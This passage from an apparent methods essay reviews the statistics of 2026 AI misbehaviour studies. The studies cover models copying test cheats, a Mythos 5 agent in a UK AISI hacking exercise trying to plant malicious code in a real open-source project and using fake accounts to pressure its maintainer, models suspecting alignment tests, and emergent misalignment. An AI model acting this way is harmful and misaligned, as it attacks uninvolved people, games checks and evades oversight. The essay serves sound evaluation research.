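Five of the six frontier models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so the experiments can't show how common the effect is across developers. Claude reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If those cases covered the usual 14 problems, Claude might still cheat on up to 19% of similar problems, at 95% confidence. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, and suggests that which model copies more may depend on the setting.

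### One incident replayed 225 times per model

In July 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI cautioned against reading the actions as 19 independent breaches, because one Mythos 5 agent took most of them.

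Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. This shows that the behaviour can occur, but its frequency is less certain. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 35%, and it applies only to further runs of the same exercises.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the incident in a simulation just before the agent submitted its malicious code, to find out what drove the attack. They added up to 16 clarifications to the agent's summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

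With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs (Wilson interval 87–100%). After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 (4–30%). For this incident, the clarifications clearly did not stop the model, and the explicit instruction usually did. But all 225 runs start from one transcript. The random choice of clarifications varied what the model knew, while the maintainer, the task and the earlier failures stayed the same.

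Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Because a second team also found a high rate, the result is less likely to depend on one team's simulator, but the replays don't add a second scenario.

Another claim depends on how one question is worded. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often attacked even though they said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm real people. When the models were instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Mythos 5 showed the gap with both questions, so the finding is better supported for that model than for models in general.

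To address the single-scenario problem, the researchers then generated 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each model two to five times per exercise. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column uses the largest possible standard error across scenarios, so the true intervals are probably narrower.

| Model | Runs | Rate | Widest 95% interval |
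|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 50–70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 23–41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 3–13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 2–12% |

Mythos 5 had the highest rate, and this result holds however the runs cluster. Its 28-point gap over GPT-6 Astra would be three standard errors even if the two models had attacked in entirely different scenarios, which is the worst case for a paired comparison. Opus 5.5 made no such attempt in 300 runs, which puts its average rate on these 100 scenarios below about 1%. If each scenario either always provokes an attempt or never does, the share of similar scenarios that would provoke one is below about 3%.

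"Similar" here means scenarios from the same automated pipeline, with the same model (Opus 5) simulating the environment and scoring the results. These scenarios may resemble each other, so 100 of them could provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent scenarios.

More scenarios of this kind would not show whether newer Claude models are better aligned. These models attacked less often, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether better alignment or this suspicion explains the decrease in attacks. GPT-6 Astra presents a similar problem, since it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

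They also suggest that attack rates may rise with capability, because the rates increased from 0% to 7% to 32% across three successive OpenAI models. The differences between these models are real for the tested scenarios. But they are weak evidence of a trend, because three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a steady increase would happen by chance one time in six.

### One language model and 83 prompts

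*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examines why training a model on bad advice about a narrow topic can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. The researcher identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. After ordinary training on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When the researcher removed those directions throughout training, the rate was zero.

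The study treats the prompt as the unit, and its interval for the 27.7% runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating all 2,100 answers as independent would give a much narrower interval, about 26% to 30%. Clustering by prompt also prevents a few prompts from dominating the result. Each of eight standard questions had 50 answers per training run, while each of the others had only four, so those eight supplied more than half of all answers.

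The drop to zero is convincing for this model, because the normally trained model gave misaligned answers to 58 of the 83 prompts and the rate fell to zero on all 58. No reasonable clustered test would change that conclusion.

It is less clear that the effect is specific to these directions. Removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, but the study drew only one such set, so the interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between random sets. Random sets would probably behave alike, since each would cover only a tiny part of the model's 5,120 dimensions. A more demanding control would remove other directions that the model uses as heavily as these, and the study acknowledges that it did not run one.

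In a separate analysis with 75 prompts, the first training step moved the model further towards misaligned answers when the training data was insecure code than when the same code was presented as teaching material. The difference was positive for 69% of the prompts, and its interval excludes zero. But all 75 prompts compare the same two training sets, so the result applies to that pair and not to harmful intent in training data generally. After full training, the order was, if anything, reversed in the model's actual answers, with misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% for the educational version.

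Changing the unit of analysis moved the p-value of a weaker result across 0.05. The researcher prevented training from changing the model's weights along related directions, which reduced a measure of misalignment by 0.541, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033 when every test row counted separately. With the prompt as the unit, the reduction was larger, at 0.647, but the p-value rose to 0.052. The study reports both results, but neither is strong evidence, and a conclusion that depends on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls is not settled.

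All these measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters, as the abstract states. The study cites other researchers who also saw misalignment fall when they removed such directions in models of two other sizes. Their results give some support to a broader claim.

### Twenty items and six changes

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models respond differently when a prompt presents a request as part of a safety evaluation, a message from a live user or a standalone request. They used 20 requests, which they call items, with two paraphrases of each. They put each paraphrase in all three framings and sampled seven responses to each resulting prompt, which gave 840 responses per model.

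They had planned to use a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item, but 20 clusters are few for that method, so they based their main results on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. This test takes one difference per item, ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. It correctly treats the item as the unit of analysis, and readers can check much of it from the published counts.

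For OLMo-3-Instruct, the evaluation framing reduced harmful responses by 3.6 points compared with the live-user framing (p = 0.024). Burnat and Davidson stress that none of the 20 items showed the opposite effect. But 14 items showed no difference, so the test depends on the other six. The exact p-value for six changes in the same direction is 0.031, and the published figure is probably a normal approximation. Leaving out any one of the six raises the exact p-value to 0.063. Also, 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses came from a single item.

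The study's first hypothesis was that these two framings would differ on at least one of two outcomes, refusals and harmful responses. The p-value for refusals was 0.141. Correcting for two tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.025. For harmful responses, the published p-value of 0.024 is just below that threshold, but the exact p-value is 0.031, so the pilot leaves the hypothesis open. Burnat and Davidson estimate that a proper test of the difference in harmful responses needs 439 items.

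There is better evidence that OLMo-3-Instruct refuses more often under the evaluation framing than when the request stands alone. The difference was 11.8 points (p = 0.007). Refusals rose on 12 items, fell on three and stayed the same on five. A sign test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives p = 0.035.

Burnat and Davidson also compared OLMo-3-Instruct with the base model from which its developers trained it, to see whether that training changed the effect of the evaluation framing. The methods disagree about how strong the evidence is:

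| Method | p-value, refusals | p-value, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered regression, normal curve | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Same regression, t with 19 degrees of freedom | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| Bootstrap over items | 0.062 | 0.18 |

They attribute the 0.18 to a known problem with standard errors for rare events. A Bayesian model gave intervals that clearly exclude zero for both outcomes, but it assumes that the framing has the same effect on every item. The results suggest that training changed OLMo's behaviour, but 20 items are too few to establish this.

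The broadest claim is that this pattern is specific to how OLMo's developers trained the model. In four models from three other families, the live-user framing produced more refusals than the evaluation framing, the opposite of OLMo-3-Instruct, and all four differed significantly from it. But a claim about training methods rests on comparing one family with three others, and with only four families, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.25.

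The differences in harmful responses also depend on which model scores the responses. With the original judge, three of the four models differed significantly from OLMo-3-Instruct, but with a second judge only one did. Burnat and Davidson report this in the abstract and call the study a pilot. Its results are best read as differences between these particular models under one judge.

### What a report should contain

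A paper should report how many scenarios, scenario templates or generators, models, developers, training seeds, rollouts per scenario and judges it used. It should also report how many scenarios the researchers wrote but discarded. Järviniemi and colleagues list scenarios and repetitions separately for every model, so readers can calculate limits on the uncertainty, which they couldn't do from a single total such as 20,111 agents.

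The most useful addition is a table with the number of rollouts and the number of misbehaving rollouts for each scenario and model. With six scenarios it takes one line per model, and with 100 it can be a downloadable file. Readers can use the table to calculate intervals for other claims, leave out scenarios they consider unrealistic and see whether a few extreme cases account for an average. In a paired experiment, the table should include the counts under both conditions for each scenario, even where nothing changed.

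The paper should state what quantity each interval describes, such as the average rate on the tested scenarios or the average over scenarios the same team might have written. It should also report what the researchers clustered or resampled, which multiplier or priors they used, and whether they chose the method before seeing the results. Finally, it should state the method's main assumptions, for example that scenarios are exchangeable or that a condition has the same effect in all of them.

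Finally, readers need to know how much the answer depends on those choices. Researchers can repeat the analysis with a second method from the table of designs, report the range of estimates when they leave out one scenario or model at a time, and add a second judge if a language model does the scoring. They should publish these checks even when the results disagree, as Burnat and Davidson did with their second judge.

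For the six-scenario example, all of this fits in one paragraph:

> We wrote six scenarios before testing, discarded none, and ran one model 100 times in each. It misbehaved in 0, 4, 10, 22, 38 and 70% of rollouts, an average of 24%. The 95% interval for the average is 21–27% for these six scenarios and 0–52% for scenarios we might have written in the same way. The second interval is a t interval on the six rates, cut off at zero, and assumes exchangeable scenarios and roughly normal rates. Calculating it on the log-odds scale gives 6–59%. Leaving out one scenario at a time gives averages from 15 to 29%.
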